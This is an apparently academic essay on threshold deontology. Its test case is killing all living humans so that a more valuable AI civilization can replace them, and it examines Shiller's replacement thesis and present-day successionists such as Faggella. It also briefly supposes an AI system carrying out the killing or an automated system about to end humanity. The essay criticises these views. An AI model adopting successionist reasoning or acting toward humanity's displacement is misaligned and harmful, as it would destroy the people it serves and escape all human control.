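# Threshold deontology and the replacement of humanity by AI

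## Rights as constraints and the proposal to replace humanity

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that rights forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, even when the act would do more good than harm, but that the ban no longer holds once enough is at stake. Philosophers usually debate it with examples like torturing one person to save a city. Advanced artificial intelligence is a much larger test case, because some philosophers and technologists now claim that artificial minds could live far better lives than humans do and that humanity ought to make way for them.

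Suppose someone could kill all 8 billion living humans without their consent, and that this would make room for an AI civilization containing far more value than humanity ever will. May they do it? This test case is the strongest form of the question. Successionists think that replacement by sufficiently valuable AI would be good, or that someone ought to bring it about. Replacement means the end of humanity, or of its hold on its own future, so that artificial minds can take its place. Most successionists picture something slow and painless instead. The test case removes both features, leaving a very large amount of value on one side and the rights of living people on the other.

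### Constraints and the surgeon

Consequentialists judge an act solely by the state of affairs it brings about. If the AI civilization would contain more value than the killing destroys, they have to permit the killing, and on the usual maximizing version of the view they have to require it. They disagree about what makes a state of affairs good. Utilitarians count happiness or the satisfaction of desires, while others add fairness or treat each breach of a right as bad in itself. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, observe that people who treat breaches of rights this way still judge acts by their outcomes, so they will commit one breach to prevent two.

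The standard counterexample to consequentialism is the surgeon case. Five patients are dying of organ failure, and a sixth, who is healthy, has organs that would save all five. We stipulate that the choice has no other effects, so nobody finds out and nobody stops trusting hospitals. A consequentialist must say that the surgeon should kill the sixth patient. Almost everyone else is repelled by this. Some consequentialists respond by assessing general rules instead of single acts, since a rule that let surgeons harvest healthy patients' organs would surely do harm. Alexander and Moore find this reply unconvincing because a person who cares only about results will struggle to say why anyone should keep the rule when breaking it does better.

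Deontologists think the recoil is correct. They hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the better outcome, and a constraint is a moral ban on such an act. Constraints are stronger than the surgeon case suggests. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a situation in which killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from intentionally killing many more. If intentional killings were simply very bad, one ought to kill the one to keep the total down, as a consequentialist would advise. A deontologist who accepts the constraint refuses even here, because the ban applies to what each person does, and preventing other people from killing does not exempt anyone from it.

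From the victim's side, a constraint is a right. The healthy patient, for example, has a right that the surgeon not kill him. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, and the usual reference is *The Realm of Rights* (Thomson 1990). To infringe a right is to act against it, permissibly or not. To violate it is to infringe it impermissibly. Someone who smashes a neighbour's greenhouse to reach a hose while a house burns down infringes the neighbour's property right, but most people would say that she does not violate it. She still owes the neighbour an apology and probably the price of the glass. A threshold deontologist needs this distinction to claim that, with enough at stake, even killing an innocent person could infringe his right without violating it. The right would remain, and so would the duty to make amends, though in the test case nobody would be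 left to receive them.

Many deontologists distinguish between doing harm and allowing it when deciding which acts a constraint forbids. In Alexander and Moore's example, holding a baby's head under water until it drowns is a killing, while walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle is a failure to save. Both are appalling, but on this view the constraint covers only the killing, and the duty to rescue is separate and usually weaker. Everyone would count the test case as a killing, whereas declining to build an AI civilization is at most a failure to bring something good into being. The two choices are easier to compare for anyone who thinks the distinction between doing and allowing is unimportant.

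Another line concerns using people as means. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit five workers unless a bystander turns it onto a siding, where it will hit one. Most people think the bystander may turn it, although the surgeon would also kill one to save five. One explanation is that the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body, whereas the bystander would save the five even if the siding were empty. Alexander and Moore describe some rights theorists as holding that the core right is a right against having one's body, labour or talents used without one's consent.

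Killing 8 billion people to make room for an AI civilization does not use them as a means, because the civilization would do as well, and perhaps better, if they had never existed. The narrowest version of the theory, which forbids only using people as a means, would therefore not prohibit the killing, and the consequences would decide whether it was permissible. This is an awkward result for a theory of rights. For rights to protect living humans here, the theory needs a broader constraint against killing the innocent or against intending their deaths, which most deontologists already accept.

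### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), set out the case for replacement in a form that one can check step by step. It comes to this:

1. Humans will have the power to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make those minds without the defects that afflict human beings.
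3. If people now alive can make later generations much better off at a "comparatively low cost" to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. The land, energy and effort that support human lives would support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could come to an end without great cost to the people alive at the time.

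His conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design creatures with significantly better lives than ours, and do so with a more efficient use of resources, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller admits that consciousness is the most disputable part of the opening assumption, but he discusses it only in a footnote. If interactions between neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can perform the same function, then a creature with the right arrangement of those parts would act as we do, and there would be considerable reason to think that it feels as we do. He says more about human defects. Evolution favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, not necessarily traits that made them happy. We age and lose our faculties, want things we cannot have, and are cruel to one another on trivial grounds. Intelligence does not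 require these defects, so a designer could leave them out.

The Future Beneficence Principle is the main moral premise of Shiller's argument, and he derives it from a less controversial judgment. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves a little by leaving later generations a ruined climate. Yet a different climate policy would also lead to different couples meeting and different children being born, so the people who inherit the ruined climate would not have existed without the policy that ruined it. They cannot complain that it made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, it must be wrong because we would be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Refusing to choose the better future then looks wrong for the same reason. He adds that almost any large policy will do some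 good and some harm in the distant future, so people who counted only the harms could hardly approve of anything.

Shiller also relies on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. He extends this principle from couples to the species, arguing that if our artificial progeny would live better than our biological progeny, we should choose the artificial ones, and that being made of silicon makes no moral difference. He thinks the reason is stronger for the species than for parents because every later generation would also benefit.

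The most natural objection Shiller considers is that medicine might perfect human beings instead. He replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easily repaired, and that even perfected humans would need food and space on a scale that artificial creatures might not. To those who say that humanity adds to the world's diversity, he concedes that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. So even his own argument does not quite require literal extinction, because he is concerned with where most of the resources go.

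Shiller says plainly that none of this supports the test case. He denies that his thesis would justify forcing the change on living people or call on anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end by generational replacement, with people raising artificial children in place of natural ones, or it could dwindle, with each generation much smaller than the one before. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this. A right to reproductive autonomy may leave everyone free to have natural children, and he concludes only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He also allows that a reader may treat the argument as a reductio, a reason to give up one of its assumptions.

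Shiller's restrictions do not follow from his principle. "Comparatively low cost" might mean low relative to the gain. If so, the protection it gives to living people shrinks as the gain grows, and with a large enough gain, the deaths of everyone alive would count as a comparatively low cost. Or it might mean low in the judgment of those who bear it. Shiller seems to have this in mind, since he says that extinction would have to take place in relative comfort. But then he needs to explain why a perpetual utopia could not justify discomfort, or worse. The obvious explanation is that living people have rights, in which case the gentleness of the proposal depends on a constraint that Shiller respects but does not defend.

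Shiller's argument leaves room for such a constraint. He calls the distinction between doing and allowing harm "highly suspect", and he treats harming and benefiting the future as two descriptions of one choice. His best reason for treating them this way is that our choices determine who will exist, so we can do little to make any particular future person better or worse off. But the 8 billion people in the test case already exist. Killing them makes particular people worse off, and each of them has a complaint that no merely possible person could have. One can therefore accept everything Shiller says about future generations and still hold that the living have a different kind of claim.

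### Faggella's "worthy successor" and the present-day successionists

Outside philosophy, the most active promoter of the idea is probably Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organizes symposiums under the title "Worthy Successor". In June 2025, *Wired* reported on one held at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks researchers and policy people what should come after humanity and how we should define and create a successor worth having.

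Sigal Samuel attended a later symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella suggested to the audience that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, the capacity to have experiences and to bear moral value. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and produce kinds of bliss and value that humans cannot imagine.

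If people matter because of the flame they carry, then passing it to a better torch loses nothing, and concern for the old torch is sentimental. Rights do not fit this picture very well, because a right protects the torch, meaning a particular person. Telling her that someone else will have better experiences in her place does not answer her objection. Faggella's definition includes something like consent in the words "gladly prefer", but it does not settle what should happen to people who meet the successor and do not prefer it.

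In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit complains that successionists seldom say who has the right to decide on replacement, or whether it should go ahead if living humans refuse. He writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery. He cites no survey, but he is very likely right about what most parents want. If he is, Shiller's voluntary version may never be possible, and people determined to replace humanity will end up closer to the test case than they intended.

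It is hard to say how many people hold such views. Samuel calls successionism highly influential and notes that the symposium drew employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the room that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. The organizers admitted Samuel on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers when quoting people, so the most extreme remarks in her report are anonymous. For example, a researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because human text had trained the AIs and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

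Press reports tend to conflate people who advocate replacement with people who would accept it or merely expect it. Shiller advocates it, on his conditions. Faggella advocates building a successor and handing it the future. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and professes no particular allegiance to biological life. Samuel interprets him as willing to do so even at humanity's expense. The unnamed researcher at the symposium accepts extinction without asking for it. Google co-founder Larry Page holds roughly the same position; according to Samuel, he thought we should let digital minds take over. In 2015, Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

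In the quotations collected in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, calls succession to AI inevitable, grants that the machines may "displace us from existence", and says that we should not resist. With the last remark he goes beyond prediction, but he is advising people to allow succession, not to kill anyone. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, is unalarmed because he thinks of future machines as our progeny, our "mind children". Kulveit also classes the views of Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil as narratives of inevitability. In the sentence he quotes from them, they say that others will start a technological revolution if we do not, but they don't express a wish for anyone to be replaced.

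Some of the evidence is even weaker. Samuel mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told Verdon online "you cannot outaccelerate me", and that the investor Marc Andreessen listed accelerationist thinkers among his patron saints. But Andreessen also wrote, in a manifesto that Kulveit quotes, that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about figures whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's text describes them as "pretty okay" with humanity's end, which is acceptance rather than the hope claimed in his headline.

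Some philosophers allow for an AI successor but deny that humans should step aside for it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They consider a successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus is about to wipe us out. Such a successor infringes nobody's rights by coming into existence, since it replaces people whom something else has already doomed.

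On the evidence here, none of these people proposes to kill anyone. But they make claims about value that, if true, would give us an enormously strong reason to replace humanity, and they mostly don't explain what would outweigh that reason.

### Between absolutism and consequentialism

Absolutism is the view that at least some constraints may never be infringed, whatever the consequences. If the ban on killing the innocent is one of them, the killing in the test case is wrong however much future value it would produce. Those who are confident that it would be wrong may wonder why anyone should consider other views.

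The reason is what absolutism implies in other cases. In Alexander and Moore's stock example, someone has hidden a nuclear device, and ten, a thousand or a million people will die unless a person tortures one innocent man. Kant's remark that it would be better for the whole people to perish than for injustice to be done commits him to refusing to torture the man, however many others would die. Many philosophers regard that as fanaticism, and as a sufficient reason to give up absolutism. The test case of replacing humanity doesn't raise this problem for absolutists, since refusing to kill 8 billion people is no catastrophe for anyone alive.

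A consequentialist can handle the bomb case easily, but can object to the test case only by doubting the facts or questioning what counts as good. Perhaps the artificial minds would not be conscious, or would not be as happy as promised. These may be excellent objections, but they make the wrongness of killing everyone depend on an estimate, so a more favourable estimate would reverse the verdict.

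Threshold deontologists try to keep what is plausible in each position. They accept what Rawling calls "threshold constraints", which ban kinds of act only up to a certain point. On such a view, one may not torture an innocent man to save two people but perhaps may do so to save a thousand. The threshold may be the same for all constraints or rise with the seriousness of the wrong. This view allows the sane answer about the bomb, but it creates a difficulty that absolutists don't face. If a million lives can justify torturing an innocent man, the threshold deontologist has to explain why a civilization supposedly worth far more than a million lives could not justify the killing in the test case. It helps that the killing would have 8 billion victims, but a defender of replacement can always imagine a larger civilization. A more promising reply is that the million people in the bomb case are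 alive and stand to lose their lives, whereas artificial minds that are never created lose nothing.

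## How a threshold on rights works

Threshold deontologists can condemn the surgeon and still allow torture to stop the hidden bomb because they follow a rule of this form:

*Infringing constraint C is permissible only if S ≥ T(C).*

S is the stakes, or how much better things would go if one infringed the constraint, and T(C) is the threshold for that constraint. If S is a net gain, consequentialists in effect set every threshold at zero, because any gain over doing nothing is enough. Absolutists think that for some constraints no value of S is enough. Threshold deontologists put T in between, and usually very high. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, argues that they have to, because someone who let trivial gains override a constraint would hardly be a deontologist. "Only if" means that reaching the threshold is necessary, but there may be other conditions, such as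 having no less harmful way to get the same result.

Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, illustrates the rule with a series of cases. Terrorists threaten to kill a hostage unless I murder someone else, and most threshold deontologists would say I must refuse. If the terrorists instead threaten to kill 400 people on a hijacked plane, the same philosophers would say I may commit the murder. So the threshold lies somewhere between one life and 400. Ellis thinks nobody can say where without being arbitrary, which is an objection to threshold deontology as a whole, but his cases show clearly how the view works.

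Philosophers define the stakes differently. Cook defines the view in terms of harm prevented, so that one may infringe a constraint if and only if doing so prevents sufficiently bad consequences. Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), uses a positive balance of consequences, and adds that the balance counts especially when it comes from averting horrors rather than from making people quite well off. The two definitions agree in the bomb case, where all of the good consists in preventing deaths, but they differ in the case of an AI civilization. If minds that are never created lose nothing, then S could be zero on Cook's definition, however happy those minds would have been.

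Some legal scholars take the formula quite literally. *Private and public morality* is part of a book in which Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina propose building threshold constraints into cost-benefit analysis. In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, Wonnell (2011) asks whether mathematical functions suit the subject, given that our moral judgments jump instead of changing smoothly and that we want people to experience rules as rules. Someone who doubts that anyone could fill in the numbers can still use the formula to keep the parts of the view separate.

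### From Nozick's remark to Moore's dam

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called rights "side constraints". In a footnote he asked whether these constraints are absolute or whether we may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid answering. Later writers often cite this brief remark as the origin of threshold deontology. Alexander and Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that even that may be inconsistent with Nozick's other views. He also emphasized that when two people are harmed, no one suffers twice the harm, which makes it unclear why a million deaths would be a catastrophe.

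Thomas Nagel had already used the word "threshold" in his essay *War and Massacre* (1972), where he gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on murder. Stelzig's *Deontology, Governmental Action, and the Distributive Exemption* (1998) treated Nozick's question as settled. Stelzig thought it undeniable that one may kill several innocent hostages if that is the only way to stop a terrorist from firing nuclear missiles at China. He concluded that rights have thresholds, not that they fail to protect people from being sacrificed for the public good.

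Michael Moore gave the view its best-known defence in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989). The article examines whether an Israeli commission was right to find the security service's methods of interrogating terrorist suspects largely defensible, both morally and legally. Moore sets a very high threshold for torturing an innocent person. In a passage that Cook quotes, he writes that almost all of an interrogator's real decisions, and perhaps all of them, will fall below it. In those cases, he thinks the ban on torture should be as binding as it is for an absolutist.

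Moore compares a threshold to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water rises behind the dam, but nothing happens downstream until it spills over the top. In Cook's explanation, the water stands for consequences, which always count towards the threshold but make no difference to what one may do until they reach it. Cook also points out that the comparison fails to capture how a threshold is set. An engineer decides how high to build a dam by studying the water it will have to hold, whereas a deontologist first asks how serious it is to infringe the constraint, and only then what consequences could override it.

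A dam can fail by overflowing, in which case it still holds back the water below its rim, or by bursting, which releases the whole reservoir at once.

### Fixed and sliding thresholds

*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) describes a case in which a man called Janik discovers a bomb that will kill 10,001 people. He can deactivate it only with a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, and removing it would kill the bystander. Killing him would save 10,000 lives on balance, compared with four when the surgeon kills one patient for his organs.

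Suppose every constraint has the same fixed threshold, a net gain of 1,000 lives. Janik may kill the bystander, because 10,000 is more than 1,000, and the surgeon may not kill the patient, because four is less. A sliding threshold gives the same answers if it is set at 1,000 lives for killing an innocent person. We can't use these two cases to decide which kind of threshold is better, because both involve killing one person.

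The difference between a fixed and a sliding threshold shows when we compare wrongs of different severity. Suppose the surgeon could save two patients by taking a pint of the healthy man's blood while he sleeps. This infringes his right over his body, but most people would surely allow it. With a fixed threshold, the surgeon may take the blood only if the threshold is two lives or fewer. But then he may also kill the man for his organs, since that saves four. A sliding threshold can allow taking the blood and still forbid the killing, because it is lower for less serious wrongs. Samantha Brennan, whom Cook quotes, makes the same point about punching someone in the nose, and Cook thinks most threshold deontologists agree with her.

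Fixed thresholds do just as badly with greater wrongs. If Janik had to kill 1,000 bystanders to stop the bomb, he would still save 9,001 lives on balance, so a fixed threshold of 1,000 would let him do it. If the threshold instead rose in proportion to the number of people he killed, it would be a million lives and he would have to refuse. In the test case, a fixed threshold likewise requires the same gain for killing 8 billion people as for killing one, after subtracting the victims' own lives. A sliding threshold would be far higher but still finite, so a defender of replacement could try to meet it by describing a larger or happier civilization.

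A sliding threshold needs some measure of how serious each constraint is. One might suspect that threshold deontologists infer this seriousness from the consequences they would accept as sufficient to override the constraint, in which case it would not explain where the threshold lies. Cook replies that a deontologist has to treat seriousness as intrinsic to the constraint, but this does not provide a way to measure it.

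### What changes at the threshold

Writers on thresholds are often vague about whether reaching one makes an act permissible or obligatory. Alexander writes that one is "permitted, and perhaps required" to do what morality otherwise forbids, and Ellis hedges in nearly the same words. If Janik is only permitted to kill the bystander, he can refuse without doing wrong, even though 10,001 people will die. Cook takes the stronger view that it is wrong to allow consequences that exceed the threshold, and Johnson also believes that Janik has a duty to kill the bystander. There could be two thresholds, a lower one at which Janik may act and a higher one at which he must.

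On the stronger view, once S was large enough, anyone able to carry out the killing in the test case would have a duty to do it, and a person who held back out of horror would be acting wrongly. It is already hard to believe that the killing would be permissible, and much harder to believe that it would be a duty.

People also disagree about what happens to the constraint itself past the threshold. It might lapse, so that killing the bystander is no longer banned. Alexander and Moore's summary in the encyclopedia, that "consequentialism takes over", suggests something like this view, which corresponds to the burst dam. Or the constraint might remain in force but be outweighed, as when water runs over a dam that is still standing. In a footnote to his 1989 article, Moore cites a similar distinction that John Rawls drew between making an exception to the norm against breaking promises and overriding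 that norm. Moore's later chapter, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), clearly supports the view that the constraint remains in force. He argues that the most stringent obligation takes priority both below and above the threshold, so constraints are overridden in a catastrophe for the same kind of reason that they prevail in ordinary life.

Alexander's complaint against threshold deontology is that, on the first view, people who were not resources for others suddenly become resources when the numbers are high enough. Cook answers that there is still something wrong with using a person as a means past the threshold, even when it is the right thing to do overall. The good the act does outweighs this wrongness but does not cancel it. Janik would have a right option, so he would not be in a dilemma where he does wrong whatever he chooses, but regret would be appropriate and he might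 owe reparations.

It is also unclear how someone should reason after reaching the threshold. Alexander and Moore mention two possibilities: maximizing good consequences in the ordinary way, or giving extra weight to the harm one personally causes. Suppose that Janik can kill one bystander and save 10,001 people, or kill two bystanders and save 10,003. If he maximizes in the ordinary way, he should kill two, since that leaves 10,001 more people alive on balance instead of 10,000. If each killing counts as heavily as 1,000 deaths, killing one scores 9,001 and killing two scores only 8,003, so he should kill one. Giving extra weight to killing seems plainly better, because it would be strange if having a good enough reason to kill one person left Janik free to kill another for a net gain of one life.

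In the test case, plain maximizing would have terrible results. Once the civilization was valuable enough to cross the threshold, there would be no reason to leave any human alive unless he was worth more than what artificial minds could do with the land and energy he used. If killing carried extra weight, each further death would have to secure enough additional value to justify it, and killing the last million people might well be unjustified even if killing the others was justified.

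The weighted method has a problem for deontologists too. If every killing counts as 1,000 deaths, then killing *k* people is permissible only when it saves at least 1,000 × *k*, which is a sliding threshold written differently. Alexander and Moore note that one can perhaps show, following Amartya Sen, that a sliding threshold always gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives special weight to what the agent does. Bernard Williams would reject both methods, since he thought that situations of moral horror are beyond morality and that in them we simply act. But he still seems to have expected us to do the right thing, and it is odd to expect that while denying that there are reasons for it.

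### Johnson's argument from respect

Most of these philosophers describe a threshold without explaining why someone who cares about rights should want one. Johnson tries to derive a threshold from respect for persons, the usual reason for believing in constraints.

Johnson starts by showing that a constraint can still matter after it has been outweighed. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to an efficient charity. Both save 10,000 lives on balance, and Johnson supposes that both are doing their duty. We admire Claudia if she gives the money at once, with excitement and pride, but we think something is badly wrong with Janik if he kills the bystander in the same spirit. We expect him to hesitate, to mourn afterwards, and to find some way of honouring the man he killed. Since both save the same number of lives, Johnson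 thinks the difference comes from the fact that Janik had to compromise someone's dignity and Claudia did not.

Ordinary regret is too weak for Janik, since anyone who hears about the case can feel it. Williams described a stronger feeling, agent-regret, in a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. But Janik, unlike the driver, chose to kill. Ordinary remorse doesn't fit either, because it implies that Janik should have acted otherwise. Johnson therefore borrows the term "tragic-remorse" from Stephen de Wijze, who applied it to politicians with dirty hands, such as a prime minister who hates torture but orders it to stop a bomb. Tragic-remorse combines guilt, shame, anguish and a kind of pride in having done what was necessary. De Wijze thinks that the person who feels it really has done something wrong. Johnson disagrees, although she suspects that the dispute is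 about words.

According to Johnson, someone who killed the bystander and felt no tragic-remorse would be open to criticism and would fail to respect his victim fully. She therefore answers Alexander that the bystander does not become an expendable resource when the numbers are high enough, because Janik still owes him something that nobody owes to a resource.

None of this shows that there ought to be thresholds. One could try to justify them by saying that human welfare also matters and sometimes outweighs dignity. Johnson doubts that a deontologist should accept this. If welfare and dignity are weighed against each other, we ought to feel the same kind of remorse whichever one we sacrifice. But suppose we could save two dying people only by brutally murdering a third, and we refuse. We might be sad that the two died, but we have no reason to feel responsible for their deaths.

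Johnson's own argument uses dignity alone. Respecting people means not doing certain things to them, such as killing or lying to them, which we can mostly do by leaving them alone. Johnson thinks respect also involves what she calls acknowledgment, which means including people in our deliberations when what we do, or fail to do, will affect them. The 10,001 people near the bomb have as much dignity as the bystander, so Janik has to include them too. Johnson argues that he has not sincerely included them unless their fate would change his decision in some situation. For an absolutist, once Janik learns that he would have to kill an innocent person, nothing about the others could change his decision. So acknowledgment requires a threshold somewhere.

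Johnson argues that it does not also require the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Actively harming someone is a much greater disrespect than allowing harm, she says, so we must be willing to allow a great deal of harm before we consider killing. For those who doubt that distinction, she puts the point another way. Frances Kamm measures how inviolable people are by how many circumstances forbid others to harm them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people are also more or less *unignorable*, depending on how often others may not allow harm to come to them. A threshold makes each of us somewhat less inviolable and somewhat more unignorable. Johnson leaves the location of the threshold to our considered judgments about cases.

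The claim about sincerity is the weak point. An absolutist could say that the 10,001 people make a great difference to what Janik does. He would spend all his money, risk his life and work through the night to save them, and he would kill the bystander if the bystander had planted the bomb. It isn't obvious that he is insincere about caring for the people he can't save just because he refuses to kill an innocent person. Johnson needs the stronger claim that we acknowledge people only if their fate could sometimes lead us to infringe a constraint for them, and an absolutist will see no reason to accept that. Still, she has shown that someone can believe in thresholds out of respect for persons rather than because he has become a consequentialist.

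### If nobody is left to mourn

After Janik kills the bystander, he is still alive, as are 10,001 people who can learn that someone was killed to save them. If the bystander had a family, Janik could apologize to them and make some kind of reparation. In the test case, everyone who might have mourned the victims is also killed, and a human killer would die with them.

Some duties might survive even this. If Janik can owe the dead bystander a memorial, it must be possible to owe something to the dead. Artificial minds could preserve our books and music and remember how we died, and if they were conscious, they might grieve for us. That would be better than forgetting us. But tragic-remorse belongs to whoever chose the killing. Minds that came into existence because of the killing could be grateful, or horrified by what was done to bring them about, but they would have no decision of their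 own to feel remorse for. An existing AI system that carried out the killing could in principle feel remorse, but only if it could be responsible for its actions.

A human killer could feel tragic-remorse before acting, and Johnson wants people to feel the weight of such a choice while they deliberate. But on her account, the remorse is a response to compromising a particular person's dignity, and nobody can think about 8 billion particular people. The killer would also know that he would never have to face their relatives or live with what he had done. His remorse would therefore be a very small burden to him and do nothing for anybody else.

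Johnson's theory does not imply that the killing would be impermissible, because she holds that the act is permissible whether or not the agent can give the victim everything that respect requires. One could revise the theory so that nobody may infringe a right unless someone will be able to make amends, which would rule out killing everyone however much was at stake. I doubt that this revision is right. If Janik, in the bomb case, knew that he and everyone he saved would completely forget the bystander, the killing would be sadder, but that would hardly be a reason to let 10,001 people die.

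The absence of mourners does weaken Johnson's reply to Alexander. She says that the bystander is not an expendable resource because Janik still owes him something. But if the killer in the test case knows that nobody will ever fulfil his obligations to 8 billion people, those obligations make very little difference to how he treats them.

Johnson's theory also creates a more serious problem for replacement, because of who would benefit from it. Stakes count towards her threshold because there are people whose dignity we would otherwise fail to acknowledge. She allows animals to count to the extent that they are sentient, and by the same reasoning, conscious AI systems that already existed could count too. But she doubts that plants or art can count directly. On her view, it might be wrong to break someone's little finger even to save a species of tree, unless losing the trees would harm enough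 sentient beings. A large amount of value is therefore not enough by itself to meet the threshold. And if we decline to create an artificial mind, we do not fail to acknowledge its dignity, because it does not exist.

A defender of replacement would do better to use Alexander's description of threshold deontology, in which a large enough balance of good can justify the killing whether or not anyone's dignity is at stake. But he then can't use Johnson's explanation of how the killing could respect its victims. Janik can tell the bystander that if he lives, 10,001 people with the same dignity as his will die, while the killer in the test case could tell his victims only that other minds, which do not yet exist, would have very good lives in their place.

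## Objections to having any threshold

Absolutists and consequentialists both reject thresholds, for opposite reasons. Absolutists think a right hardly counts as one if it can be overridden to save 1,000 lives. Consequentialists ask why saving 999 lives cannot justify a killing if saving 1,000 can. The absolutist objection is harder to answer in the test case, because absolutism supports the conclusion that nearly everyone wants there.

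### The case for absolutism

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation), and he also thought that duties could never really conflict. That is easy to believe of a ban on killing the innocent, because a person can always comply by not killing, whatever other people are doing. A duty to save lives could hardly be absolute in the same way, since there are often more people in danger than anyone can save.

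Elizabeth Anscombe went further in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), refusing to argue with anyone who thought it an open question whether one might procure the execution of an innocent man, because she thought such a person had a corrupt mind. On her view, a good person never considers murder as an option, and so never works out how many lives would justify it. Alexander and Moore attribute her refusal to impatience with the question, and it is little help to someone who has to decide what to do in the bomb case. But Anscombe was right that considering an option can itself be disrespectful. For example, a patient who learns that his surgeon would kill him to save enough other people, even if the number required is very high, has some reason to look for another surgeon.

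Absolutism also has a practical argument in its favor. If the terrorists in Ellis's case know that someone will refuse to murder to save one hostage but will do it to save 400, they know how many hostages to take. Nobody has any reason to threaten an absolutist with larger numbers. An absolutist can't rely on this argument alone, because it appeals to the effects of being an absolutist, but vulnerability to such threats is a real weakness in any right that gives way at a finite threshold.

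Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, took the absolutist side in a case about hijacked aircraft. Its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down a law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that let the armed forces shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were about to use it to kill people on the ground. The court relied on the first article of the constitution, which protects human dignity, and held that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. It reasoned that the passengers are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers, and that by shooting them down the state would kill them "as a means to save others" and would decide on its own whether they live. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* quotes the court's president as saying that an infringement of dignity "is not permissible".

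The judges rejected several arguments for making an exception. One was that passengers consent to the risk of being shot down when they board, which the judges called an "entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges replied that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and that people on the ground usually could not be sure the passengers were doomed. A third was that the state has a duty to protect the people the plane would hit, but the judges held that the state may perform that duty only by constitutional means.

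The same reply can be made to successionists who call the end of humanity inevitable, since they come close to arguing that we are doomed anyway. Even if machines will one day replace humanity, people alive now have a right to the time they have left. The judgment also helps with a second problem, which is that a ban on using people as means does not cover the test case, because the killer has no use for his victims. The passengers are not strictly a means either, since shooting down the plane would protect the people on the ground just as well if the plane were empty. The judges objected more broadly to the state disposing of innocent people as if they were things, and killing 8 billion people to make room for better minds would be a plain example of that.

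The judgment is less absolute than it first appears. The judges said that a law authorizing the killing of innocent passengers was inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist", so their conclusion rested partly on uncertainty. They did not decide whether someone who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. They also left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy the community and its legal order, because the law was not about such attacks. Such attacks would be a natural place for a threshold, but it would not help a defender of replacement, because killing everyone would destroy the community that the sacrifice is supposed to save.

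For an absolutist, then, the killing in the test case is wrong however happy the artificial minds would be. But an absolutist must also let a million people die in the bomb case, and a variation on the test case has an even worse result. Suppose that an automated system is about to kill all 8 billion of us, and that the only way to stop it is to kill one innocent engineer, who will otherwise die with everyone else. The rule against killing us to replace us also forbids killing the engineer, so the absolutist must let humanity end, even though the engineer would live only a few minutes longer.

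One could soften this by saying that killing the engineer would be wrong but that we should praise whoever did it. Alexander and Moore object that such a morality gives no guidance, since the person choosing would not know whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise. After thinking about the engineer, it is hard to deny that there is a threshold, even if it is far above a million lives.

### Arbitrariness

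A threshold has to fall at a particular number. Alexander and Moore ask why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. Nagel's example of a threshold for murder was fifty. It is hard to imagine an argument that would decide between fifty and 1,000, let alone between 999 and 1,000.

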